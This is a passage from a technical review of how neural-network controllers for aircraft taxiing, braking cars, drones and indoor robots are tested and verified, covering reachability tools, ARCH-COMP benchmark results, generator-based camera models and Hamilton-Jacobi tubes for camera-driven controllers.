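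Gaps in the data make a learned region too small. If no driver in the 300,000 interactions swerved onto an empty hard shoulder at speed, the network has no example of that escape. Several choices in FREA and SaFeR tend to make the region too large. FREA's failure function counts contact with other vehicles and SaFeR's counts only contact with the attacker, so both treat an escape over the kerb as a success, and SaFeR also treats an escape into a third car as one. FREA also assesses each attacker separately, but two cars that each leave a way out may together leave none. Both methods look for the tested car's best response without assuming a worst-case opponent. Their learned values reflect how the other cars behaved in the data, whereas Chou and colleagues' certificate holds against every disturbance in the model.

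The boundary also depends on the size of the crash penalty. In the exact theory, a crash could score −18 or −1,000 without changing the boundary, because V would be negative either way. But a network fitted to data averages over similar situations. If a state scores +1 whenever the car escapes and −18 whenever it crashes, the average turns negative once more than one case in 19 ends in a crash. With a penalty of 12, which Chen and colleagues also tried, the threshold is one in 13. They chose their settings partly by looking for an average V near zero across the data, a rule of thumb unrelated to braking distances. They acknowledge that the region is unstable under different settings and attribute this to limited data.

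The direct evidence that the learned regions are accurate is mostly visual. Both papers show plots in which the infeasible zone around a car grows with speed, as it should, but the zone could still be several metres too wide.

Better checks exist. To confirm that a failure was avoidable, a tester can return to the start of the failed run and search for a sequence of inputs that survives it. One such sequence is enough. Confirming that a crash was unavoidable is harder, because failing to find an escape doesn't prove that none exists. That takes a reachability computation, which is feasible for a single attacker. The relative position of two cars, their relative heading and their two speeds make five state variables, about the most that a grid solver can handle. Comparing the network with the grid solution would show how often the network errs in each direction, and by how many metres. Neither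 Chen and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues report such a comparison.

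## From 2018: passing sets of states through neural networks and camera models

The learned feasible regions in those driving tests have no error bounds. Other research seeks guarantees about the tested controller itself, using the over-approximated forward sets introduced in the Background, each of which covers infinitely many rollouts. Verisig, an early tool that computes such sets for neural-network controllers, appeared in 2018.

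Checking a network on its own, against rules about its inputs and outputs, is easier but doesn't show which errors matter. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, gives the example of a collision avoidance network that should always advise the pilot to descend if the other aircraft is above and both are in level flight. The network could break that rule for a second and still avoid a collision.

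A digital controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its output in between. For each interval, the tool first computes a set containing every output the network can give for the current set of states. It then applies the dynamics to get a set containing every possible next state, and repeats both steps from that set.

### Intervals and false alarms

The simplest set is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function, often *ReLU*, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the tool uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it swaps the two. ReLU never decreases as x increases, so applying it to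 the bounds of the sum gives the bounds of the output. This is fast, and the resulting box always contains every output the network can produce from the input box.

The box can also be far too large. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1], so the difference has the range [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, allowing one to be 0 while the other is 1, even though both come from the same x.

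In a closed loop, this error builds up. For example, a robot might start between 0 and 1 m to the right of a line, with a controller that moves it halfway back at every step. At position x the correction is −0.5x, so the true range halves with each step. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the correction as independent, so it turns the bounds [a, b] into [a − 0.5b, b − 0.5a].

| Step | True range (m) | Computed range (m) |
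|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.13 | −1.63 to 1.75 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.06 | −2.5 to 2.56 |

If failure means being 2 m or more from the line, the computed set touches the failure set at step 4, even though the real robot keeps getting closer to the line. This false alarm can't serve as a test case, because no starting state leads to that failure.

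### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

More elaborate sets record how quantities depend on each other. In a *zonotope*, each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. With one shared unknown, ε, the robot's position is 0.5 + 0.5ε and its correction is −0.25 − 0.25ε. Their sum is 0.25 + 0.25ε, which gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5.

Zonotopes are exact for weighted sums but not for a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. If the input ranges from l to h, the tool encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = h/(h − l):

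λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λ(x − l).

For an input x between −1 and 1, the output lies in a band between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and the position within this band becomes a new unknown. If two identical neurons receive this input, each gets its own new unknown, and the computed difference between them is [−0.5, 0.5]. The true difference is 0, so this range is still too wide, but it is half as wide as the interval result. JuliaReach, an open-source reachability package, passes zonotopes through the network. CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses *polynomial zonotopes*, in which unknowns can be multiplied together, so the set can have curved sides.

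A *star set* also has a centre and unknowns, but the unknowns must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, a tool can split the set in two, leave the positive part unchanged and make the neuron's output 0 in the other part. Splitting adds no over-approximation, but each split can double the number of pieces, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, is built on star sets and can also save time by using a single, looser enclosure instead of splitting.

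*Taylor models* are well suited to the dynamics. They consist of a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. JuliaReach uses them for the motion between control updates. Verisig also uses them for the network, if its neurons apply a smooth function such as the sigmoid σ instead of ReLU. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ), so Verisig rewrites the network as a dynamical system and passes it to Flow*, a Taylor-model tool for differential equations. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) says this approach only works for networks with few inputs and neurons.

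With any of these sets, a tool can reduce the error by cutting the starting region into small boxes and analysing each separately. Each variable the tool cuts along multiplies the number of boxes.

### What the tools could prove by 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results for four tools on 12 benchmark systems, all run on the same server. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

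The benchmarks include 23 cases, counting variants. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, settled 21 of them, proving that the system meets its requirement in 14 and finding a violation in seven. CORA settled 20, plus one for a smaller set of starting states, and JuliaReach settled 15. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof in some of the cases. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

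| Case | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | unknown |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
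| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, fewer starts | unknown | – |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, about twice as many as a grid-based HJ solver can handle, yet CORA needed only half a minute. The number of control steps can matter more than the number of state variables. In the cart-pole case, the controller of a cart balancing a pole acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the error can grow at each of 500 steps. CORA proved the requirement only after reducing each variable's starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

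No tool solved the docking case, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form. The margin is also very small at one corner of the starting region, where the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a slight over-approximation can exceed the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof when it halved the range of starting speeds, which leaves a wide margin.

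The two navigation controllers both steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, so engineers can make a controller easier to verify by changing how they train it.

The tools used sets to prove safety, but they found violations mainly by simulating runs from individual starting states. CROWN-Reach found a violation by the second double-pendulum controller by simulating a run from one corner of the starting region. CORA simulates random runs first, and if one fails, recomputes it with sets to rule out a numerical error.

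A proof also depends on how often the controller is assumed to update. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its output continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a starting state from which the continuous version violates it. Both results can be correct because the two versions are different systems.

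NNV last took part in ARCH-COMP in 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) lists 15 cases that it settled and attributes NNV's failure on the rest to sets that were too large. For the single pendulum, NNV had to split the starting region into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took less than one second. Later work compared NNV directly with HJ reachability. The tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach was faster.

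### Cameras have no equation

The controllers in the competition take numbers such as speed and distance as input. A camera adds a stage between the state and the network that no equation describes. The image of a runway depends on the aircraft's position and on the sunlight, the skid marks and everything else in view.

Analysing sets of images directly is difficult. Even the reduced image that TaxiNet receives has 128 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2¹²⁸ cells. Most combinations of pixel values also look like static, and a proof that covered them all would require the controller to handle inputs that no camera on a runway will ever produce. Testers can exclude the static by allowing each pixel to differ only slightly from a real image, but this also excludes shadows and skid marks, which change some pixels greatly.

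### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second network, a *generative adversarial network*, to produce the images. Its generator turns an aircraft's cross-track and heading errors, plus two random numbers called *latent variables*, into an image. Its discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The latent variables represent whatever the state leaves out, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

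Most verification tools accept only simple layers, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller generator, with four layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to imitate the original. They then connected its output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network takes the two errors and the two latent variables as inputs, and its output determines the steering angle, so it can be analysed like any controller that reads the state directly.

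The analysis divides the two-dimensional state space into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a zonotope method bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The dynamics then give a list of cells that the aircraft could enter next. Working backwards, the program marks every cell beyond the runway's edge, then repeatedly marks any cell that has a marked cell on its list, until no more can be added. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway, as long as the camera images are ones the generator can produce. The marked cells form an over-approximation of the reachable tube.

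In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. Many of these failures are probably unavoidable. At 5 m/s and 30 degrees outwards, an aircraft 1 m from the edge crosses it in 0.4 seconds, and this controller steers only once a second. A forward analysis showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

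These guarantees cover only images that the generator can make. To find out how many real images that includes, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing a single pixel from white to black. One of two candidate generators produced only views between the centreline dashes, and it scored clearly worse on this measure.

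But the 10,000 training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the generator had no inputs for weather or time of day. The check also shows only whether the generator can make the real images, not whether it makes unrealistic ones, which could lead the analysis to report failures that would never happen in reality. Katz and colleagues saw such images at the edges of the latent range and cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8 to remove them.

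### Composition and unrolling

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the over-approximation in this method to two sources. Within a single step, the method bounds the steering angle for the whole cell, then combines the largest heading error in the cell with the largest steering angle, even if no single state has both. Between steps, it rounds each result up to whole cells and starts the next step from all of them.

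To reduce the first error, they kept the link between state and steering, which they call *composition*. One way is to add the dynamics to the network as a final layer and analyse the two together. This method failed for the aircraft because the tool's initial bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the dynamics is infinite. Instead, they passed star sets through the network exactly and enclosed the dynamics in a linear approximation with an error bound.

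They reduced the second error by *unrolling*, which meant chaining two copies of the whole loop, from generator to dynamics, and rounding to cells only after the second. Starting from one cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling to 25. When the sets stopped changing, the aircraft's possible positions and headings near the centreline filled 661 cells with the original method and 240 with both improvements.

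The difference determines whether a proof succeeds. In one variant, Cai and colleagues gave the aircraft a less-trained controller. The original method's set left the runway after 15 seconds, but this was a false alarm, because the improved methods proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method avoided a false alarm. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, the total computing time for the aircraft was 51 hours with one step and 3,955 hours with two.

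Cai and colleagues' second case is a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle, using camera images of 32 × 32 pixels. The state consists of distance, up to 60 m, and speed, up to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. They ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to find unsafe ones, then tried to prove the others safe. The rows below are for a controller with convolutional layers, the usual design for images, at three control rates.

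| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 20 updates per second, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that is almost stationary and nearly 60 m from the obstacle. A very slow car moves less than 2 cm in 0.05 seconds, but if it starts at the edge of its cell, it still crosses into the next one. The method then treats that entire 0.6 m cell as reachable, including its far edge. The computed set can therefore advance 0.6 m every 0.05 seconds, or 12 m/s, and it reaches the obstacle in about 5 seconds.

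A slower control rate means fewer roundings per second and therefore fewer undecided cells, but simulations found slightly more unsafe cells at the slower rates. Choosing a controller by the number of cells proved safe would therefore favor the one that brakes worst. For a tester, the undecided cells are worth searching further, because 5,000 simulations from each found no failure but the analysis could not rule one out.

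A version with transformer layers and colour images gave almost the same results at 10 updates per second, leaving 776 cells undecided. Cai and colleagues describe their work as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers. However, the proof covers little more than one image for each distance. This version's image generator has four latent variables, drawn from a standard normal distribution in training, but the proof covers only values within ±0.01. All four fall in that range in about four out of a billion draws. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the problems still to solve.

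### Geometric camera models

A tester who knows the exact shape of the scene can calculate the image without a generator. Habeeb and colleagues build scenes from coloured triangles and compute what a pinhole camera would record. If a corner of a triangle is at sideways position x₀ and a distance D ahead of a camera at sideways position x, it appears in pixel column

⌊ f·(x₀ − x) / (w·D) ⌋,

where f is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel and the brackets mean rounding down. Because of the rounding, the image changes only in jumps. Habeeb and colleagues define an *image-invariant region* as a set of camera positions with identical images. The network gives the same command throughout such a region, so running it once is enough, and the tool never has to analyse its layers.

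The tool, AirVerif, splits the starting region into image-invariant regions, moves each one according to its command, checks for collisions on the way and splits the result again. This procedure is exact for the model. But the number of regions can grow exponentially, so a second version merges regions that have the same command into one larger shape. If this shape hits an obstacle, the tool traces the collision back through the original regions to check whether a real starting state leads to it, which eliminates false alarms.

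Habeeb and colleagues tested the tool on a model of a road-following drone with a 49 × 49 pixel camera and three commands (left, straight and right). At a distance of 10 m, one pixel spans about 15 cm. But each visible corner must stay in the same pixel throughout a region, so the regions are tiny in detailed scenes. The drone started anywhere in a 1 cm cube and flew 9.5 m. In most of the more detailed scenes, the exact version had no answer after 30 minutes. The merged version produced an answer for every scene within 45 minutes. For the most complex scene, however, Habeeb and colleagues had to cut the starting cube to a quarter of its volume to prove safety.

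They also used the regions to search for collisions, and compared this with simulating random starts for 30 minutes. Both searches tried the most dangerous-looking options first. In seven of the nine scenes, simulation found no collisions, while the region search found between 1 and 12. In the other two scenes, collisions were common, and simulation found 23 and 15, while the region search found 8 and 3. These results suggest the regions are worth the effort when failures are rare.

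The model is much simpler than a real flight. The drone is a point, its camera always faces the same way, nothing else moves and the lighting never changes. Habeeb and colleagues suggest building the triangles from scans of real test tracks and explain how to add rotation, but their experiments include neither.

### Perception contracts

A third replacement leaves out the images. Engineers divide the state space into pieces and assume a limit on the network's error in each one, for example that the estimated position is within half a metre of the true one. They prove that the robot is safe for any estimates within those limits, then test how often the real network's error stays within them. Hsieh and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with *safe approximate abstractions*, and Astorga and colleagues in 2023 with *perception contracts*.

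For the braking car from the Background, the contract could require the detector to register the obstacle by the time it is 45 m away. The car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so any detector that satisfies the contract is safe at that speed. The proof involves only the car's physics, and testers can check the detector on real photographs.

The detector can violate the contract without causing a failure. If it registers the obstacle at 42 m, it breaks the contract but the car still stops in time. Testers who count violations will therefore report some harmless errors, much as an over-approximated set raises false alarms. Also, a detector that satisfies the contract on a sample of photographs may still violate it elsewhere.

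### Whether the failures are real

A failure found with a camera model may not occur in reality if the model is inaccurate. If the generator draws a centreline in the wrong place, the network may steer off the runway only in the analysis. Cai and colleagues accept that proofs have the same limitation, since safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. They defend the method as a form of analysis that goes beyond simulations and tests.

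In response, Habeeb and colleagues cite 2020 track tests by Fremont and colleagues. Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on a real track, and 93.3 per cent of the safe runs stayed safe. This is encouraging for finding test cases, since most of the simulated failures also occurred on the track, but less so for proofs, because about one in 15 runs that were safe in simulation became unsafe on the track. The figures also come from a driving simulator, so they are weak evidence about failures found with a generator of 128-pixel images.

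A tester can check a suspected failure with one rollout that uses images from the full simulator and, if the failure recurs, then on a test track. The states that the analysis marks as safe have no such quick check, because an error there means the generator left out an image that matters, and nobody knows which one. For TaxiNet, the generator was trained on images from a flight simulator, and from 2022 researchers skipped the generator and queried the simulator directly.

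## 2022 to 2023: sampling a camera-driven controller in a simulator

A flight simulator can render the view from an aircraft's wing at any position a tester chooses, although it has no formula for that view. Chakraborty and Bansal didn't need a formula, because a grid solver uses the controller's action only at the grid's nodes. They put the simulated robot in the state at each node, rendered the image, ran the controller on it and recorded the action.

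### A search over states instead of images

Write S(x, E) for the image the camera records in state x. E stands for everything outside the robot, such as the building, the weather and the time of day. As long as E stays the same, each state produces one image and each image produces one action, so the camera and the controller together act as a single function of the state:

π̂(x) = π(S(x, E), x).

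The second x is there because some controllers also read part of the state directly, such as the speed. The recorded actions give the value of π̂ at every grid node, and the solver computes the reachable tube by using these values in the equation for a fixed controller. The tester then collects the camera images from states in the tube and looks for what they have in common.

This replaces a search over images with a search over a few state variables. In the aircraft study, an image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers, and no search could cover all the combinations. But for a given wing-mounted camera, runway and time of day, the aircraft's position and heading determine the image. These are only three numbers, so a grid over them samples the whole range of images. The drawback is that a new time of day changes every image, so the tester has to render them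 all again and compute another tube.

An aircraft that starts at the runway's edge and points outwards will leave the runway however accurate the network's estimates are, so the tube can include states whose images the network interprets correctly. To find the failures that the network causes, Chakraborty and Bansal needed a second tube for comparison.

### TaxiNet by day and by night

For the TaxiNet task, Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 nodes. It covers cross-track errors of up to 11 m, heading errors of up to 28 degrees and downtrack positions from 100 to 250 m. Neighbouring nodes are 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading. The X-Plane simulator rendered an image for each of the 1,030,301 nodes. Their project page shows two rollouts that start from the same position with different headings. The aircraft fails from the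 start inside the tube and completes the task from the one outside it.

For the second tube, they gave the same steering law the aircraft's true position and heading, as if the network made no errors. This tube lies inside the first. The states only in the first tube are avoidable failures caused by the network's errors.

Failures in both tubes may also be avoidable with a better steering law. For example, suppose an aircraft is 8 m from the centreline and points 28 degrees outwards. Even with perfect estimates, it crosses the 10 m line after about 1.4 seconds, because the law begins by turning it back at 19 degrees per second and eases off as the heading improves. A steady turn of 38 degrees per second would have kept it within 9 m, provided the nosewheel can turn by 34 degrees. The comparison therefore identifies only the failures that better vision would prevent.

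Most of the failures that the network added were near the edges of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal plotted the network's errors at 160 m downtrack, and the largest were where the aircraft was close to an edge and facing away from the centreline. From there, the camera captures only a small part of the runway. The plot of errors closely resembles the tube, partly because the states with the worst view are also the ones that leave the aircraft least room to recover.

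The most informative failure appeared at 110 m, where the tube was unusually large for starts on the right of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal ran a rollout from one of these starts and looked at the images along the way. The runway has a marking there, which they identify as a pedestrian crossing. The network mistook it for the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it and left the runway.

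Chakraborty and Bansal tested this explanation by covering the marking with a runway-coloured patch and repeating the run. The aircraft then completed its task. The tube for nine in the evening gave further evidence. At 110 m it was smaller than the morning tube, although cameras usually perform worse in the dark, and the same start no longer led to failure. At night the marking was too dim to mislead the network. To check this, they blended the marking as it looks in the morning into the night image from that start, in varying proportions. The network's error in position shrank as the marking became dimmer.

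These tests give good evidence for one starting state, but they don't show how much of the enlarged tube at 110 m is due to the marking. A tester could find out by covering the marking in every image and recomputing the tube, which would take at most another day of rendering.

Darkness had the opposite effect further along the runway. At 190 m, the night tube was larger than the morning tube near the left edge. From a start in this region, the aircraft returned to the centreline in the morning but ran off the runway at night. The centreline is barely visible in the night images, and Chakraborty and Bansal conclude that poor lighting caused the failure. Their conclusion is plausible but less well supported than the explanation for the marking, because they didn't repeat the night run with only the centreline made brighter.

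### The indoor robot

The second case study is a wheeled robot that uses a single colour camera to drive through offices to a goal. Its controller comes from *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (Bansal, Tolani and colleagues, 2019). A neural network takes the image, the robot's speeds and the goal's position, and outputs a *waypoint*, an intermediate position to head for. A conventional planner then computes a smooth path to the waypoint.

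Bansal and colleagues trained the network on scans of two real buildings and tested it on 185 tasks in a scan of a third. The robot reached its goal without a collision in about 81 per cent of them. On a real robot, the same network succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Bansal and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that the robot tended to fail when it was too close to an obstacle or had to backtrack.

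Chakraborty and Bansal set out to map these failures in a section of one building. The robot's state has five variables: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed and turn rate. Their grid has 51 points for each position variable and 21 for each of the others, which gives about 24 million states.

Because this robot has a goal, they computed a *backward reach-avoid tube*, which contains the states from which the robot reaches the goal without first hitting anything. Let r(x) be positive when the robot is within 0.3 m of the goal and negative otherwise, and let l(x) again be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The step-by-step relation from the Background then becomes

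W(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), max{ r(x), W(x + δ·f, t + δ) } }.

Taking the maximum means a run succeeds if the robot is at the goal now or will get there later, and taking the minimum means the run still fails if the robot is touching an obstacle now. A state is in the reach-avoid tube if W is positive.

Chakraborty and Bansal treat every state outside this tube as unsafe. These include states from which the robot gets stuck or runs out of time without hitting anything, so a tester interested only in collisions has to check for them with a rollout.

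Many failures began with the robot close to furniture. In these runs, the planned path led around the obstacle but didn't turn sharply enough, and the robot hit the corner of a table or the leg of a chair. At such close range, the image shows little of the obstacle's outline, and a small error in the waypoint is enough to cause a collision. When Chakraborty and Bansal moved one starting position further back, the network produced a better waypoint and the robot reached its goal. However, moving back both improved the view and gave the robot more room, so the test can't separate the two effects.

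Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable. Chakraborty and Bansal didn't compute a tube for an ideal controller because they considered the robot fully controllable, which would mean that an ideal controller could succeed from any state outside an obstacle. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that starts from rest, but the state includes speed. A robot driving at 0.3 m/s straight at a wall 5 cm away must brake at 0.9 m/s² or more to stop in time.

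Narrow gaps caused another group of failures. The robot's circular base is 40 cm wide, but the network steered it into a narrower gap between a chair and a table. The network also had trouble with gaps that were wide enough. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding depth information to the input, but the evidence for this from the 2019 experiments is mixed. In simulation, a planner that used perfect depth images and had no memory succeeded in about 87 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the camera-driven controller. On the real robot, the planner without memory failed in all 20 trials. Bansal and colleagues found that the real depth sensor missed shiny bicycle frames and thin chair legs.

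The tube also revealed failures unrelated to tight spaces. The robot usually drove well along hallways, but in one place the network put the waypoint inside a wall. When Chakraborty and Bansal gave this wall the colour of another one, the waypoint moved back to the floor. The wall had been a light white, like many floors in the training data, so the network may have learned to treat that colour as a sign of free space, although the researchers left this for later work to confirm. Elsewhere, the robot drove into a glass door with the floor visible behind it. Covering the glass in the image made the network choose a waypoint that led away from the door. These two tests are better evidence about causes than moving the robot, because each changed only one object in the image. But each test corrected the waypoint for only one image, so they don't show how many of the surrounding failures would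 disappear.

### How much time the method saves

Chakraborty and Bansal compare their computing times with the time needed to run a rollout from every grid state. They estimated the rollout times from nine runs of the aircraft and ten of the indoor robot. The last two rows of the table show their totals divided by the number of states.

| | Aircraft | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 5 |
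| Grid states | 1,030,301 | 24,087,861 |
| Time for the method | 6.5 hours | 6.5 days |
| Estimated time for all rollouts | 67.5 days | 13,000 days |
| Method, per state | 0.023 s | 0.023 s |
| Rollouts, per state | 5.7 s | 47 s |

By these figures, the method is about 250 times as fast for the aircraft and 2,000 times as fast for the indoor robot. But a tester who wants to find a failure doesn't need a rollout from every state. Chakraborty and Bansal also tried random starts, and needed an average of 145 rollouts to find the failure caused by the runway marking. At about 6 seconds each, that takes about 15 minutes, whereas the reachability computation takes 6.5 hours to produce any result. Random testing should find a first failure even sooner for the indoor robot. If one task in five fails, as in the 2019 simulations, it should take about five rollouts, or four minutes.

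In return for the longer wait, the tester gets a map of the state space. Random search could complete about 3,900 rollouts in the same 6.5 hours, and about 27 of them would fail because of the marking. The tester would still have to recognise that these 27 share a cause and separate them from the other failures. Spread evenly over the three state variables, 3,900 starts would form a grid of about 16 points per axis, compared with 101 for the reachability computation. The enlarged tube at 110 m is easy to see on the finer grid.

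One advantage of the coarser map would be that each rollout uses a fresh image at every step and needs no estimates between grid points. For a team that mainly wants to know whether the controller has serious faults, a few hundred random rollouts are a sensible first step, and the finer map is worth computing once those rollouts stop turning up new faults.

Most of the saving comes from storing the controller's actions, although Chakraborty and Bansal attribute it to dynamic programming, the backward calculation that reuses the result for each state. If an image takes 0.023 seconds, a rollout that takes 5.7 seconds involves about 250 images. The grid method renders one image per state and stores the controller's action, so it needs about one 250th as many images. A tester could also use the stored actions in forward rollouts, interpolating between those at the nearest grid nodes at each step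 instead of rendering an image. A million rollouts of 250 steps would take about 250 million lookups, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

The backward solver has no great advantage over rollouts with stored actions, since it also has to update a million nodes at each time step. The 67.5-day figure is for rollouts that discard every image after use. A comparison with rollouts that store actions would have been a fairer test of what the HJ equation contributes, but Chakraborty and Bansal don't report the time for those.

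The equation is more useful when the system has a disturbance or a choice of controls. A rollout follows a single sequence of gusts, while the solver computes the worst gust at every node as it works backwards. Both case studies use a fixed controller in still air, so they don't benefit from this.

More recent work also suggests that fast rollouts can be effective at finding failures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) revisits the braking car that Cai and colleagues had left partly undecided at 20 updates per second. It uses the same image generator in place of a simulator, so each image takes little time. Sampled rollouts found failures in 3,464 of the 10,000 cells. Set-based analysis then proved all the other cells safe, so the rollouts had missed no unsafe cells. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours of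 graphics-card time, and the rollouts needed less compute than any other part. This was an easy case for sampling, with only two state variables and failures in a third of the cells. A fault that occupies a thin slice of a five-dimensional space would be much easier to miss.

### Why the tube is an approximation

The solver uses the controller's action only at the grid nodes and assumes that the action changes smoothly in between. A neural network's output might not change smoothly, and the images don't either, because an edge in the scene jumps from one pixel to the next as the camera moves. Suppose the nearest nodes are at 119.5 m and 121 m. If the network misreads the runway only between 120.2 m and 121.2 m, the computation may detect the fault or exaggerate it. If the fault lies between 119.7 m and 120.8 m, the computation misses it.

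This is a greater concern for the indoor robot. With 21 headings around a full circle, neighbouring headings are about 17 degrees apart. Two robots that leave the same spot on neighbouring headings are about 30 cm apart after a metre, more than the robot's radius, so one may hit a table leg that the other passes. A finer grid is impractical, because 101 points on each of the five axes would require 10 billion images and about seven years of computing at the same speed. A tester can at least render images halfway between nodes and compare the network's actions with the interpolated ones. Where they differ, the tester needs to confirm the tube with rollouts.

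Without a limit on how much the action can change between nodes, the computed tube may be too large or too small, so a state outside it isn't proved safe. The proof by Katz and colleagues does cover every state in a cell, but only for the images their generator can make. The generator's training images came from a stretch that began about 300 m down the runway. If both teams measure from the same end, the marking that caused the network's error at 110 m is well outside that stretch, and the proof doesn't cover it. Chakraborty and Bansal found the error because they used the simulator's own images, but they can't rule out a similar one between two nodes.

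Their computation also stops at 250 m. An aircraft that starts 210 m down the runway and rolls at 5 m/s passes that point after 8 seconds. They compute the tube without images from beyond that point, so they would miss a misleading marking at 260 m.

The function π̂ depends only on the present state, which rules out controllers with memory. If a network averages its estimates over the last ten images, two aircraft in the same position can receive different commands because they arrived by different routes. The contents of the memory would have to be added as state variables, and a grid can't handle many of those.

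A controller may act on an old image even if its network has no memory. In the taxiing benchmark, as Akinwande and colleagues describe it, the steering angle changes only once a second. Bansal and colleagues' indoor robot follows each planned path for up to 1.5 seconds before it takes another image. At 0.3 m/s, it can cover 45 cm in that time, more than its own width. The HJ equation describes a controller that responds to a new image at every instant, which could make the robot appear better at avoiding obstacles than it is. Forward rollouts with stored outputs would model these delays more easily, because the program can apply each stored command or path for the full interval before looking up the next one.

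The scene also has to stay still. If a person walks down the hallway, the image depends on where the person is, so the person's position and speed become state variables. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that the real robot could get around a chair they kept moving into its way, but a tube for a fixed scene can't predict when the robot would fail to avoid it. Slow changes such as the weather are easier to handle because a tester can compute one tube for each condition. The computation required limits how many conditions the tester can cover, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. Later work by Lin and colleagues replaces the list of conditions with a range of possible perception errors.

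All the failures occurred in a simulator. Both networks also learned from simulated images, so the faults don't come from a mismatch between training and test images, and engineers have good reason to take them seriously. Whether they would occur in reality depends on details such as the brightness of a marking at nine in the evening. The real robot succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, which shows that the navigation network can handle real images, but those trials took place in other buildings and didn't test any of the failures from the tube.

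### Finding the causes

The computation identifies the states that lead to failure, but not what in the images is responsible. Chakraborty and Bansal searched for the causes by hand. They looked for places where the tube had an unexpected shape, ran a rollout from a state there, examined the images and guessed at a cause. They then tested the guess by editing an image or moving the robot.

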